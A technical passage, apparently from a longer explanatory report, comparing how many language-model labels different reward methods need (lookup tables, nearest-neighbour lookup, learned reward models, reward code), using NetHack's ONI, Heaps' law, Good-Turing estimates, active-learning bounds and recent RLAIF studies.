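| 100 million | 100,000 | 0.05% |

A hundred times as much experience produces ten times as many distinct captions. New captions become rarer but never stop appearing. With $b = 0.8$, the same increase in experience would produce 40 times as many distinct captions.

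ONI's figures are compatible with the range for English. If its agent saw 200 to 400 million messages and 810,000 distinct captions, $b$ would be just under 0.6 with $K = 10$, or about 0.46 with $K = 100$. This check is rough because one measurement can't determine two constants and the speed of the language model limited the number of labels.

The failed ranking run does not fit Heaps' law, because its list levelled off at about 70,000 captions and the law has the count keep rising. The count can also rise faster than the law predicts. The law describes a source that stays the same, but an agent that learns to reach a new part of the dungeon may suddenly meet many new captions.

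A researcher doesn't have to cover every caption, though. Heaps' law holds when the $k$-th most common caption has a frequency proportional to $k^{-1/b}$, so one can calculate how many captions a table needs for a given coverage. The figures below assume that there are unlimited possible captions and that the most common ones are labeled first.

| $b$ | Captions needed for 90% coverage | Captions needed for 99% coverage |
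|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | 60 |
| 0.6 | 19 | 590 |
| 0.8 | 5,700 | 57 million |

Going from 90% to 99% takes ten times as many labels with $b = 0.5$ and ten thousand times as many with $b = 0.8$. A table can therefore need few labels or impractically many, depending on $b$. The real requirement is higher than these figures because the episodic count correction gives less weight to repeated messages.

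### Estimating how much is still unseen

The agent's own log shows how often the table will meet a new caption. I. J. Good published the method in 1953, having developed it with Alan Turing during their wartime work on German ciphers. The Good-Turing estimate is

$$P(\text{next message is new}) \approx \frac{N_1}{m},$$

where $N_1$ is the number of captions that have appeared exactly once among $m$ messages.

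In the invented example of 100 games, 3,000 of the 20,000 messages were captions that appeared only once, so the estimated chance that the next message has a caption not yet in the log is 15%. If one message were removed from the log at random, there would be a 15% chance that no copy of it remained, and the next message is in much the same position as the one removed.

Even a table with labels for all 3,110 captions in the log would therefore miss about 30 of the 200 messages in the next game. Another 100 games would add roughly 3,000 captions.

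The estimate can also be used to find $b$ quickly. Under Heaps' law, the share of new messages is $bD/m$. Setting this equal to the estimate, $N_1/m$, gives $b \approx N_1/D$. In the invented example, $b$ is about 3,000/3,110, or 0.96, so the number of distinct captions grows almost in proportion to experience.

The estimate assumes that the messages are independent draws from a fixed source. But an agent's messages come in bursts, and its policy changes as it learns, so using a log of recent games and recalculating often would be safer.

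### A rule with fewer parts than the list

If each caption names one of 400 creatures and one of 20 events, such as killing or wounding the creature, a table needs $400 \times 20 = 8{,}000$ entries to cover every combination.

Now suppose the language model gives numerical scores, and each score is the sum of a number for the creature and a number for the event:

$$s(i,j) = a_i + b_j.$$

This rule has only $400 + 20 = 420$ parameters. If the scores are exact, 419 labels are enough to determine all 8,000. The number is one less than 420 because adding 1 to every $a_i$ and subtracting 1 from every $b_j$ leaves every score unchanged. A researcher could get labels for killing each of the 400 creatures, and then for the other 19 events with the newt alone. If killing a newt scores 2, wounding a newt scores 1 and killing a dragon scores 9, then wounding a dragon must score $9 + 1 - 2 = 8$.

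The table grows faster than the rule as the game gets more varied. Another 100 creatures would add 2,000 entries to the table but only 100 parameters to the rule. If the captions also named one of 10 weapons, the table would need 80,000 entries and the rule would need 430 parameters.

A real reward model would need more than 419 labels. If the captions came up at random, covering every creature at least once would take about 2,600 labels, and more if some creatures were rare. A yes-or-no label also carries less information than a score, because it shows only whether the sum is above or below a cutoff. ONI's network takes letters as input, so it would first have to learn that captions consist of a creature and an event. But if only the event mattered, 20 well-chosen labels would be enough.

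Choosing the best 419 questions may mean asking about captions the agent has never seen. ONI doesn't do this, but a language model can judge an invented caption as easily as a real one. *Robust Regression of General ReLUs with Queries* (2026) shows how much the freedom to ask about invented examples can matter, even when the labels contain no mistakes. It studies a ReLU, a common building block of neural networks that outputs zero on one side of a boundary and a rising value on the other.

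With $d$ inputs, a learner needs at least about $d$ labels, even if it can ask any question. If it must choose from a fixed random pool, it needs roughly $d/p_+$ labels, ignoring logarithmic factors, where $p_+$ is the share of the pool with a non-zero label. If only one example in 1,000 has such a label, the learner may need hundreds of labels to find each useful one. A reward model that must learn from rare helpful messages could face a similar problem.

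### Exceptions to the rule

Killing one's own pet is a bad idea in NetHack, although killing monsters is usually good. Suppose that feeding a pet dog is good and killing it is bad, while killing a hostile jackal is good and feeding it is bad. An additive rule would have to satisfy

$$a_{\text{dog}} + b_{\text{feed}} > 0, \qquad a_{\text{jackal}} + b_{\text{kill}} > 0,$$
$$a_{\text{dog}} + b_{\text{kill}} < 0, \qquad a_{\text{jackal}} + b_{\text{feed}} < 0.$$

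Adding the two conditions in the first line gives a positive sum for the four numbers, but adding the two in the second line gives a negative sum for the same numbers. No choice of parameters can satisfy all four conditions, however many labels the model trains on.

One solution is to add a parameter for killing the dog. With 50 such exceptions, the rule would have 470 parameters, still far fewer than 8,000. But if the exceptions have nothing in common, they are hard to find, because labels on ordinary combinations don't help locate them. A random sample of 1,000 different combinations would include about 6 of the 50, and finding all 50 would take nearly all of the 8,000 labels the table needs.

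A reward model needs fewer extra parameters for exceptions that share a cause. If killing any pet is bad, one extra parameter for the combination of "pet" and "kill" covers every kind of pet, provided the caption mentions that the creature is a pet.

Once the language model has labelled an exception, a table stores that label exactly, while a network trained on hundreds of helpful kills may treat one contrary label as noise. A system could use both, taking the stored label if there is one and the network's prediction otherwise.

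### Why nearest neighbours become expensive

Nearest-neighbour lookup extends a label to everything within a certain distance, so the number of labels depends on how much space there is to cover. Suppose each input is a point in a cube with sides of length 1, and each label covers a small cube with sides of length 0.1. Covering a square takes $10^2 = 100$ labels and covering a cube takes 1,000. In $d$ dimensions, it takes

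$$n = \left(\frac{1}{r}\right)^d$$

labels, where $r$ is the side of the small cube. With 10 dimensions and $r = 0.1$, that is 10 billion. Halving $r$ to make the matches more accurate multiplies the number by $2^d$, or about 1,000 in 10 dimensions.

The nearest stored example also gets farther from a typical input as the number of dimensions grows. If points are spread evenly through a unit cube, a smaller cube that contains 1% of them has sides of length 0.1 in two dimensions, 0.63 in ten and 0.95 in a hundred. With a hundred randomly chosen labelled examples in a hundred dimensions, a typical input would differ from its nearest example in many respects.

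Sentence embeddings often have hundreds of dimensions, but real captions don't fill that space. If captions vary in only three or four ways, nearest-neighbour lookup may need a manageable number of labels. However, differences that are irrelevant to the reward still affect the distance between captions. A learned reward model can learn to ignore a potion's colour when it doesn't matter, whereas lookup with a fixed distance needs a separate label for each colour.

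### A proven limit on the number of questions

*Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning* (Kong and Yang, 2023) proves that, under certain conditions, the number of labels depends on the complexity of the reward rule and not on the number of situations. In the paper's method, the agent first explores without reward and collects a pool of situations and actions. An algorithm then chooses which of them to show to a teacher, who judges each action good or bad. The system fits a reward model to the teacher's answers and uses it to plan a policy.

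The algorithm considers every reward rule that the model could represent. It picks the example on which two rules can differ most while nearly agreeing on the examples already chosen. Choosing examples this way doesn't require the teacher's answers, so the teacher can label them all in one batch.

The main measure of complexity is the eluder dimension, which is roughly the length of the longest list of inputs in which every answer could still surprise someone who knew all the earlier answers. A table with 8,000 unrelated entries has an eluder dimension of 8,000, because no entry gives any information about another. A linear rule, which multiplies each of $d$ known features by a weight and adds up the results, has an eluder dimension of about $d$.

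The number of questions is at most about

$$\tilde{O}\!\left(\frac{H \cdot \dim(\mathcal{F})^2}{\Delta^2}\right),$$

where $H$ is the number of steps in an episode, $\mathcal{F}$ the set of rules the model can represent, and $\dim(\mathcal{F})$ the larger of its eluder dimension and a second measure of its size. The symbol $\tilde{O}$ means that the formula leaves out constant and logarithmic factors. The factor $H$ appears because the method learns a separate reward rule for each step of the episode.

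The margin $\Delta$ describes how clear the teacher's answers are. Kong and Yang assume that the probability that the teacher answers "good" always differs from one half by more than $\Delta$. A teacher who is right at least 80% of the time has a margin of about 0.3. They also assume that $\mathcal{F}$ contains the true rule, and that the world either has a limited number of states or changes according to a linear model with non-negative features.

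The number of states and the required accuracy $\varepsilon$ of the final policy affect the formula at most through the hidden logarithms. The agent may need far more exploration in a larger world, but it doesn't need more labels unless the reward rule also becomes more complex. In standard methods, the number of reward queries grows at least as fast as $1/\varepsilon^2$ and also depends on the complexity of the world.

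The formula gives a poor estimate of the actual number of labels. With 420 parameters and a margin of 0.3, $420^2/0.3^2$ is about 2 million, before including the factor $H$ and the missing constants. The language model could instead judge each of the 8,000 combinations 67 times, with the majority answer used as the label. If its mistakes were independent, these 536,000 answers would give at least a 95% chance of getting every entry right. The bound therefore doesn't prove that the additive rule needs fewer labels in this example, although it does show how the number of labels would grow with that rule.

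Kong and Yang also ran simulations in a small world with a linear reward. To come within 0.02 of the best possible policy, their method needed about 70 questions, compared with about 200 when it did not choose which questions to ask. To come within 0.01, it needed about 150 questions and 2,000 steps in the world. They left tests with deep networks for later work.

### Later results

Ji, He and Gu (2024) prove a similar result for comparisons in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*. They assume that the reward is linear in $d$ known features. Their method collects a comparison of two answers only when the outcome is uncertain enough, and needs about $d^2/\Delta^2$ comparisons however long it runs, where $\Delta$ is the smallest difference in reward between the best answer to a prompt and any worse one.

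Ji and colleagues adapted the idea to real language models by training on the model's own prediction when its confidence was high and requesting a label only when it was low. This used about half as many labels as the standard method and gave slightly better benchmark results. The reduction is useful, but it is a much weaker result than a limit on labels that stays fixed as the amount of experience grows.

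*Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* (2023) has to measure the complexity of differences in reward between two sequences of actions, because comparisons never reveal the reward of a single action. It also examines the trade-off between the number of questions asked and the number of mistakes made while learning.

*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* gives a bound that depends on the particular set of comparisons rather than on the worst case. The bound's main term is close to the theoretical minimum, as long as no preference is too one-sided.

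*Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) considers an agent that learns from a fixed set of recorded experience. Part of the agent's shortfall in performance is due to the recordings, which labels can't reduce, and part is due to uncertainty about rewards. The most useful labels are on situations that the best policy would visit. Since nobody knows that policy in advance, the method favours labelling situations that have uncertain rewards and lead towards situations that currently look valuable. This could save labels in a varied game, where many possible situations never come up for a good player.

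### Where the guarantees break down

A single borderline case can weaken Kong and Yang's bound, because the margin must hold for every situation and action. If the language model's labels for one dagger are split almost evenly, with a margin of 0.01, the bound is 900 times as large as with a margin of 0.3.

Kong and Yang also analyse a weaker condition that allows some answers to be close to 50/50 if such cases are rare. The number of labels then depends again on the size of the world and the required accuracy. In the most favourable version, the bound for a world with separate states can grow as fast as $1/\varepsilon^4$, where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error, so halving the error could require 16 times as many labels.

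*Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) presents a more optimistic result, an efficient algorithm that needs exponentially fewer labels without assuming low noise. This means the number of labels grows with the logarithm of the required accuracy. Cutting the error from 1% to 0.01% would take about twice as many labels instead of 100 times as many. The savings still depend on how widely the possible rules disagree, so some rules still take many labels to learn.

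This analysis applies only to random mistakes. ONI's language model hardly varies its answers, so asking it the same question 67 times would mostly produce the same answer. If that answer is wrong, it still counts as correct under the theory.

A misspecified reward class, meaning one that doesn't contain the true rule, causes a different problem. The additive rule can't represent the pet exception, so extra labels can't remove the mistake. Choosing which situations to label by how much the candidate rules disagree may even hide it. After training on enough creature deaths, every rule the model can represent may predict that killing the dog is good, in which case the algorithm detects no uncertainty and never requests a label for that case.

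For neural networks, the usual bounds on the number of labels may be no better than those for a lookup table. A single ReLU with an adjustable threshold can output zero on a long list of inputs and a positive value on the next one, so the labels for earlier inputs may not predict the next label. The maximum length of such a list grows exponentially with the input dimension. Kong and Yang mention a bounded eluder dimension only for much simpler classes, such as linear functions and polynomials of limited degree.

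The number of parameters in a network doesn't predict how many labels it will need either. The final layers of ONI's classifier alone contain over 165,000 parameters, yet it seems to have worked with 2,000 to 3,000 labels in the subsampling test. A worst-case bound allows for every rule the network could represent, but ordinary training tends to find fairly simple ones. Learned reward models can therefore need fewer labels than the bound implies, but nobody can calculate in advance how many.

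Researchers have to rely on measurements instead. Asghari and colleagues measured a tenfold saving in labels and predict a thousandfold one. Together, these figures imply that the number of labels their method needs grows roughly as the square root of the number the conventional method needs. This relationship is an extrapolation, because only the tenfold saving comes from an experiment.

### Paying for a program instead of labels

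A language model can also write a program that computes the reward, as in Eureka and Text2Reward. The program reads variables such as the position of a robot's hand and returns a number at every step, without calling the language model again. The number of calls therefore depends on how many programs the researcher tries, not on how many situations the agent encounters.

In the example with 400 creatures, a program could give a reward whenever the event is a kill and the target is not a pet. One line covers all 400 creatures and the exception for pets. The program requires a variable that shows whether the creature is a pet, and the language model has to include the exception when it writes the program.

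Zheng and colleagues point out that these systems need either the environment's source code or a detailed description of its variables. The rule must also be short enough to write as explicit logic. They consider it unclear how such programs could handle images or free text. NetHack's messages are easier to handle than most text because a program could search for fixed phrases such as "You kill".

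The first program often doesn't work well, and testing it requires training an agent. In *Automated Rewards via LLM-Generated Progress Functions*, Sarukkai, Shacklett and colleagues compared their method with Eureka on 20 tasks for a pair of simulated robot hands. Eureka tried 80 reward programs per task, each with its own training run, and needed 48 of them to match rewards experts wrote by hand.

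Their method, ProgressCounts, has the language model write something simpler, a program that measures progress. For swinging a cup, the program returns the distance from the hands to the handles and the error in the cup's angle. The system divides these measurements into bins and rewards the agent for reaching a bin in proportion to $1/\sqrt{c}$, where $c$ is the number of visits to that bin, so rarely visited bins earn a larger reward. The program therefore only has to describe progress roughly, and the language model doesn't have to decide how much to reward each part of the task.

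ProgressCounts tried four programs per task and averaged a 59% success rate, slightly better than Eureka. A person had to write a short description of each task and a small library of helper functions for the whole set.

At 100 million steps per run, four programs take 400 million steps of training and 80 take 8 billion. In the cost formula, $n$ is now the number of programs, and $p$ includes a full training run for each. Running every program in full is reasonable for a short robot task but slow for NetHack. At ONI's speed, trying four programs would add three full runs, or about 56 hours, to the one the researcher needs anyway. Trying 80 would add about two months of machine time. ONI's labelling adds little time because it happens while the agent trains.

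### When each method is cheapest

| Method | What its cost grows with | When it is likely to be cheapest |
|---|---|---|
| Exact-match table | Distinct inputs worth covering | Inputs repeat often and labels are cheap |
| Nearest-neighbour lookup | The space of inputs, exponentially in the number of dimensions | Inputs vary in only a few ways, and similar inputs deserve similar rewards |
| Learned reward model | Complexity of the rule, plus its exceptions | New inputs keep appearing but follow a fairly simple pattern |
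| Reward code | Programs tried, each with a training run | The state is readable, the rule fits in a short program and training is quick |

The choice between a table and a learned model also depends on the price of a label. The learned model is cheaper when

$$(n_{\text{table}} - n_{\text{model}})\,p > T + N u.$$

If an hour on either machine costs the same, ONI's classifier has to save about 120,000 labels to break even. It probably can't save that many on the Oracle task, where the lookup table may need no more than 25,000 labels in total. The classifier would then be worth its cost only if it trained a better agent.

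The number of labels that must be saved falls quickly if the labeller needs more compute per label. At the speed Klissarov and colleagues estimated for Llama 2 70B, one comparison takes about 2.6 seconds of processor time on a V100. If each label took that long, saving about 4,000 of them would be enough.

More variety has the same effect. With cheap labels and the Heaps' law example in which $K = 10$ and $b = 0.5$, the agent would meet its 120,000th distinct caption after 144 million messages. If all of those captions were worth covering, a classifier that needed only a few thousand labels would become cheaper soon afterwards. With $b = 0.6$, the agent would meet its 120,000th distinct caption after about 6 million messages.

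## Images and free text, where inputs rarely repeat

A lookup table suits NetHack because the game's captions come from a limited stock of phrases. Camera images, recorded movements and long written answers are nearly always new. For these inputs, the exponent $b$ in Heaps' law is close to 1, so the number of distinct inputs grows about as fast as the agent's experience.

### Why exact matches almost never happen

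A small colour image of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 numbers, and an exact-match table returns a label only if every one of them is the same as in a stored image. If a robot arm moves slightly, hundreds of them can change. A simulator may produce identical images while nothing in the scene moves, but the agent has the least to learn from those images.

Recorded movements are no easier to match. In *Online Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-augmented Feedback from Large Language Model*, Tu, Sun and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated robot arm on a language model's judgements of ten-step segments of movement. Each step has ten numbers, so a segment has 100: three per step for the gripper's position, one for how far it is open, and three each for the positions of the object and the target.

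Many of these numbers are related. If only 20 vary independently, and each has a 50% chance of matching after rounding, two segments would match about one time in a million. The language model compares two segments at a time, so the table could reuse a stored comparison only if both segments matched, which would happen about one time in a trillion.

The longer a written answer is, the less likely it is to repeat exactly. Suppose two answers to the same question have a 95% chance of agreeing on each next word, as long as they have agreed so far. Two 10-word answers would then be identical 60% of the time, but two 1,000-word answers only about 5 times in $10^{23}$.

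Questions repeat during training, but storing one label per question would be useless. GRPO, a common training method, has the language model write several answers to a question and rewards each according to how far its score is above or below the group's average. If every answer got the same stored label, every score would equal the average, and the model would have nothing to learn from.

These figures come from simple assumptions, not from measured repeat rates. Short captions, like those NetHack already provides, would make images easier to match. But another model would have to caption every image, and the table is meant to avoid calling a model for every input. The practical choice is therefore between judging every sample and training a reward model on judgements of some of them.

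### Comparing images

*RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) trained a reward model on the judgements of a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text. The program stores images of what happens while the agent practises. After every $K$ rounds, it draws $M$ random pairs of images and sends them to the vision-language model with a short description of the goal.

The vision-language model first describes and compares the two images in text. Given a second prompt, it then turns this comparison into one of three labels: the first image is better, the second is better, or there is no clear difference. The program discards pairs with no clear difference and trains the reward model on the rest with the Bradley-Terry loss. It then recalculates the rewards for all the agent's stored experience, so a new label also changes what the agent learns from old images.

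Over $R$ rounds, this takes about $MR/K$ labels, each requiring two prompts. The researcher sets the number of labels in advance, and it doesn't rise with the number of different images the agent sees.

Wang and colleagues tested their method on seven simulated tasks, including opening a drawer, folding a cloth and moving a glass of water without spilling it. With five runs per task, it did better on all seven than other ways of getting rewards from images and a text description. On every task except folding the cloth, it also matched or beat a reward model trained on correct comparisons, which the program derived from the task's true reward.

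These results didn't require very accurate labels. The vision-language model was right more often than wrong on every task, but it made more mistakes when the two images showed similar progress. The learned reward was also noisy, with many small dips during successful attempts.

The type of label mattered too. Agents did worse on every task when the reward model was trained on scores between 0 and 1 that the vision-language model gave to each image. On the drawer task, this reward model predicted 0 throughout a successful attempt, probably because nearly all of its training scores were 0.

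### Two thousand comparisons of movements

Tu and colleagues limited each run to 2,000 queries to a language model, GPT-4o-mini. Training took 500,000 steps, so the model answered one query for every 250 steps. It read the coordinates as text and judged which of two segments came closer to achieving the task. It then judged the same pair in the opposite order, and the program kept the label only if both answers agreed. In four tasks they examined closely, this check removed 34% to 38% of the pairs.

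The labels that passed the check were only 65% to 72% accurate, measured against the task's own reward. If the mistakes were random, a 30% error rate would require about six times as many labels as error-free labelling, according to the earlier formula for noisy labellers. The mistakes probably weren't entirely random, since early in training both segments often fail and neither is clearly better.

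To get around this, the language model also wrote an imaginary segment that achieved the goal better than the preferred one. The program added these two segments to the training data as a pair and automatically labelled the imaginary one as better. The imaginary segment didn't have to be physically possible, because the reward model only needed to learn which positions were desirable.

On eight robot-arm tasks, the agents did about as well overall as agents trained on comparisons derived from the true reward, though they learned some tasks more slowly. In a separate test on four tasks, success rates were much lower without the imaginary segments. The 2,000 queries were therefore enough only because the language model supplied good examples as well as judgements.

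Tu and colleagues also measured the price and speed of queries on the drawer task. The table below compares their budget with labelling every step, using their averages and assuming that queries run one after another.

| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Label accuracy | 73.9% | 80.1% |
| Price per query | $0.004 | $0.081 |
| 2,000 queries | $8, 2.2 hours | $162, 5.6 hours |
| 500,000 queries | $2,000, 23 days | $40,500, 58 days |

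These prices date from 2024, but the ratio between the last two rows depends only on the number of queries, which the reward model reduced by a factor of 250.

### One method across several kinds of task

*On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making* (Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues, 2024) applies Motif's method, which trains a reward model on comparisons, to web pages, the word game Wordle, NetHack and three robot-arm tasks. Llama 3 judged text, and PaliGemma, a small vision-language model, judged images. The paper also tests direct scores for each observation, reward code, and similarity between embeddings of the observation and the goal.

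Only the reward model trained on comparisons worked in all four areas. Direct scores did nearly as well on the web tasks, which are short and vary little, but much worse on harder tasks such as NetHack. In a further test, agents with the comparison-based reward averaged 89.9 across the four areas, while agents with human-designed rewards averaged 86.3. PaliGemma received extra training before the robot arm result.

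The method with a reward model did better than the one that judged every observation, but the two also used different types of label. Wang and colleagues found that scores worked badly even with a reward model, so scoring may account for part of the gap.

The paper doesn't state how many comparisons it used, so it doesn't show how many labels each task needed. When PaliGemma judged attempts to sweep a cube into a hole, the agent succeeded only 15% of the time. Further training PaliGemma on about 100 images with captions written by GPT-4o improved the agent's results considerably. A small number of labels can therefore help improve the judge as well as the reward model.

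Wordle is a partial exception to the rule that inputs rarely repeat. The researchers used a list of 200 words, which allows at most 40,000 combinations of hidden word and first guess, so a table could cover many of the positions after one guess. A second guess raises the limit to 8 million combinations.

Without exact repeats, the episodic count correction also stops working, because it counts identical inputs. In NetHack, Klissarov and colleagues replaced it by showing the language model two sequences of observations instead of two single observations, and asking it to avoid repetitive sequences. This worked about as well as counting, but only if the labels covered the agent's current behaviour and the reward model also took earlier observations into account.

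*Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) trains the policy directly on a vision-language model's preference labels, without a reward model. The policy network, rather than a reward model, then has to generalise from those labels to situations the vision-language model never judged.

### Two ways to reward written answers

Reinforcement learning can also train a language model to write better answers. The language model is the agent, and it receives a reward for each finished answer. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways of getting that reward from a second language model, the labeller.

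The first trains a reward model before reinforcement learning begins:

1. The labeller receives a text and two possible answers and writes down its reasoning. The program then reads the probabilities that the labeller assigns to "1" and "2" as the better answer. It repeats this with the answers in the opposite order and averages the results, because the order can influence the choice.
2. The reward model trains on these probabilities. A label of 0.6 to 0.4 therefore has a weaker effect than one of 0.95 to 0.05.
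3. The policy writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the policy. The labeller does no further work.

The second has no reward model. The policy writes an answer, and the labeller rates it from 1 to 10. Instead of taking a single rating, the program reads the probability $P(i \mid y,x)$ of each rating $i$ for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and computes the average

$$s(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i\,P(i \mid y,x).$$

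If the labeller assigns probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 to ratings of 6, 7 and 8, the average rating is 7.1. The program rescales this average to a range from −1 to 1 and uses it as the reward. This method needs a label for every answer the policy writes, whereas the first method needs only enough labels to train the reward model.

Lee and colleagues tested both methods on summaries of Reddit posts and on helpful dialogue. The table shows how often people preferred the model's answers after reinforcement learning to its answers before it. The small labeller was the same size as the policy.

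| Source of the reward | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model, human labels | 73% | 64% |
| Reward model, large labeller | 71% | 63% |
| Reward model, small labeller | 68% | not reported |
| Direct scores, small labeller | 74% | 66% |

With the small labeller, people preferred the summaries produced with direct scoring to those produced with the reward model 60% of the time. Lee and colleagues suggest that training a reward model loses some of the labeller's judgement. They also point out that the reward model becomes out of date as the policy changes, because it was trained on the original policy's answers. But here too, one method used comparisons and the other used scores, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the reward model.

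The reward model was also unlikely to save much computing time in this test, because it was the same size as the small labeller and had to score every answer as well. Producing a label ($p$ in the cost formula) and computing a reward ($u$) probably took similar amounts of computation. A reward model is more attractive when the labeller is larger. The larger one agreed with people's choices of summary 78% of the time, compared with about 63% for the small one, and the system only has to run it while collecting the labels.

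### Reward models trained on AI labels in 2026

*RM-Distiller* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) says that training reward models on the preferences of large language models has become standard practice. It gives the cost and delay of querying a large model as reasons not to use one directly as the reward. Large models are also still used to judge answers directly. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (not the statistical review mentioned earlier) describes a move towards rewards based on rubrics, which are lists of criteria for marking an answer and suit tasks whose answers a program can't check.

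Zhou and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model on GPT-4o's judgements of 10,000 examples from an existing dataset. On RewardBench, where a model has to pick the better of two answers, their model scored 79.5. A reward model trained in the usual way scored 70.3, and GPT-4o scored 82.4.

Their method gets more information out of each example. GPT-4o takes a rejected answer and corrects it with as few changes as possible, so that the reward model can't tell the two versions apart by their length or style. In one example, the rejected answer uses `L[0]` to get the last element of a list in Python, and the corrected answer changes only this to `L[-1]`. GPT-4o also scores both answers, and the reward model learns the difference between the scores by minimising

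$$L_{\text{margin}} = \big[(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l))-(s_w-s_l)\big]^2,$$

where $s_w$ and $s_l$ are GPT-4o's scores for the better and worse answers. If they are 8 and 5, the reward model should also score the answers 3 apart. An ordinary comparison would only show that the first answer is better.

Counting 10,000 examples understates the labelling work, because for each one GPT-4o has to write its own answer, explain the problem, make the correction and assign the scores. Zhou and colleagues show that these extra steps improve the reward model, but not that they reduce the total labelling work.

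### Measured savings against judging every answer

*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) provides the clearest measurement of the savings. Ye and Benton trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan experiments in AI alignment research. A stronger Claude model, standing in for a human expert, wrote a detailed critique of each answer and then scored the answer out of 100.

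First, they trained each model with the expert scoring every answer. The average score rose by 39 points for the stories and 18 points for the plans. They then measured how much of this improvement other methods could achieve, using

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{R-R_0}{R_{\max}-R_0},$$

where $R_0$ is the average score before training, $R_{\max}$ the average after training with the expert, and $R$ the average with the method under test. For the stories, recovering 80% means an improvement of about 31 points.

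In their most successful method, a second copy of the model being trained learns to imitate the expert's critiques and scores, then serves as the reward model. After a few hundred training steps, the expert grades a fresh set of answers, the reward model trains on those too, and the cycle repeats. The table shows the amounts of expert labelling they tried.

| Model and task | Labels at the start | Labels at each update | Share recovered |
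|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, stories | 20,000 | 10,000 | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B, stories | 9,000 | 4,500 | about 80% |
| Qwen3-8B, stories | 3,000 | 1,500 | about 80% |
| Haiku 4.5, plans | 6,000 | 3,000 | 100% |
| Haiku 4.5, plans | 3,000 | 1,500 | 100% |

For the stories, Ye and Benton report getting the full improvement with a third of the labels, and about 80% of it with as little as a twentieth of them. Judging by their figures, scoring every story took about 150,000 labels, so these fractions are roughly 50,000 and 7,500 labels. For the plans, a tenth of the labels was enough for the full improvement.

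They also tried putting the expert's advice in the reward model's prompt instead of training the model. With about 3,000 labels, a fiftieth of the full number, this recovered at most 35% of the improvement for the stories and about 35% for the plans. For the plans, the original prompt did slightly better, recovering 39%. Choosing which answers the expert should grade did not change how well the prompted reward models agreed with the expert.

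The written critiques mattered more than the scores. A reward model trained on the scores alone, with as many labels as in the first row of the table, stopped being useful within 200 steps of each update. One trained on the critiques alone worked as well as one trained on both. Each label in this study therefore contains far more information than one of ONI's yes-or-no labels, and costs more to produce.

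The reward model saves expert labels but may not save computing time, because it is as large as the policy and writes a critique of every answer before scoring it. Using it is worthwhile if the expert is a person or a very expensive model, but may not be if the expert is only slightly larger than the reward model. The results come from two tasks, with one or two runs per method. A language model may also be easier to imitate than a human expert.

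*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the statistical review, treats the bias of AI labels as a central question and describes 2026 work on combining many AI labels with a small number of careful human ones.

### How far the labels generalise

In NetHack, a reward model can do well partly by memorising common captions. With new stories or images, it has to generalise from its training data. The 3-billion-parameter model that Zhou and colleagues used scored 57.3 on RewardBench as an untrained judge and 79.5 after training on GPT-4o's judgements of other answers. That improvement is more direct evidence of generalisation than an agent's success in a game.

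Some of a reward model's ability comes from earlier training rather than the new labels. Haiku 4.5 recovered 39% of the improvement with a reward model trained on no expert labels, and Qwen3-8B recovered 8%. ONI's small network starts with no knowledge of language, so the number of labels these larger models needed is a poor guide to how many the small network would need.

Reward models also generalise only over a limited range. Ye and Benton retrained Qwen3-8B from scratch using reward models saved at different stages of the first run. The first reward model, trained only on the untrained policy's stories, did not recover the full improvement, but the second and third, also trained on later stories, did. This supports Lee and colleagues' explanation that a reward model becomes out of date as the policy changes, and is a reason to spread labelling over the whole run, as ONI does.

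None of these studies includes a lookup table, so they can't show how many labels a reward model saves compared with one. An exact-match table would almost certainly fail on these tasks, so testing it would reveal little. Nearest-neighbour lookup would be a more useful comparison. It could give each new story the score of the most similar story the expert had graded. If that worked nearly as well as a reward model, much of the saving would come from reusing labels on similar inputs rather than from training the model.

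The savings are also measured against a different baseline from those in NetHack. Ye and Benton's factors of 3 to 20 compare a reward model with judging every answer. Compared with labeling every step, ONI's lookup table already reduces the number of labels by a factor of about 2,500, because most steps have either a repeated caption or none.

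## What goes wrong when a reward model generalises badly

A faulty label in a lookup table affects the reward for only one input, but a learned reward model can spread the error to inputs that the language model never labelled.

### One wrong label, one missed exception

As an invented example, suppose an agent can encounter 100 captions of the form "You kill the {monster}!" The 99 about hostile monsters deserve a reward, but the one about the agent's own kitten does not. The agent can also encounter 200 captions of the form "You see here {item}.", none of which deserves a reward because this agent can't use items. Suppose, for simplicity, that the reward model gives every caption of a given form the label that most of the labelled captions of that form have.

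The table below shows how many captions get the wrong reward. A missed reward is a 0 that should be a 1, and an undeserved reward is a 1 that should be a 0.

| What the language model labelled | Lookup table | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| 40 hostile kills, all correctly | 59 missed | 1 undeserved (the kitten) |
| The same 40, but with the newt wrongly labelled unhelpful | 60 missed | 1 undeserved (the kitten) |
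| 40 hostile kills and the kitten, all correctly | 59 missed | 1 undeserved (the kitten) |
| 20 item messages, all wrongly labelled helpful | 20 undeserved | 200 undeserved |

In the lookup table, the wrong label on the newt makes only one caption's reward wrong, but it stays wrong for the whole run, and newts are common. In the reward model, 39 correct labels outweigh the wrong one, but 40 labels on hostile monsters also outweigh the correct label on the kitten. Both the newt and kitten labels disagree with the rest, and nothing in the data shows which is the mistake.

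A real network doesn't have to follow the majority. The outputs of ONI's classifier moved close to 0 or 1, so it may have memorised many of its labels. It would then get the kitten right and the newt wrong, as a lookup table does, but its outputs for anything unlabelled would still be guesses. Zheng and colleagues don't report how often the classifier contradicted a label.

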